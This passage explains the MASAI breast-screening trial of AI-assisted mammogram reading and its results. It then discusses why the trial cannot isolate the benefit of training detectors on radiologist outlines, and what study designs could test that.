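The best clinical evidence comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial, whose results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, included more than 100,000 Swedish women aged 40 to 80. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* describes how it worked. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a commercial AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system could also highlight suspicious areas for the radiologists.

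AI-supported screening found more of the cancers that need treatment and did not increase false alarms. It also reduced interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and tend to be aggressive. These results are much stronger evidence than a high AUC on stored images, because the researchers followed the women for two years after screening. There is no comparable evidence yet for pathology foundation models. *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs*, a 2026 review, describes the evidence for them as mainly retrospective, with little proof of clinical benefit.

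The system in the trial had learned from more than 200,000 examinations from institutions around the world. Live Science does not report whether radiologists had outlined the cancers in those examinations or supplied only the diagnoses. Either way, the trial could not isolate the effect of feature guidance, because it compared screening with the system to screening without it. The groups differed in whether the detector was used, whether areas were highlighted, and how many radiologists read each mammogram. Even if the developers used outlines, the benefit could have come from the large, varied dataset or from giving the riskiest cases a second reader.

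To isolate the effect of the guidance, researchers would need two detectors trained on the same examinations, one with outlines and one without. A new trial comparing them would need to be very large. If each group had 50,000 women, 300 of them with cancer, and the outlines raised the share of cancers found by two percentage points, the groups would differ by only six detected cancers, which could easily be chance. Running both detectors on the mammograms that the trial has already collected, where the researchers know which women later developed cancer, would be much cheaper. That would show which detector finds more of the cancers, but not how radiologists would respond to either detector's marks.
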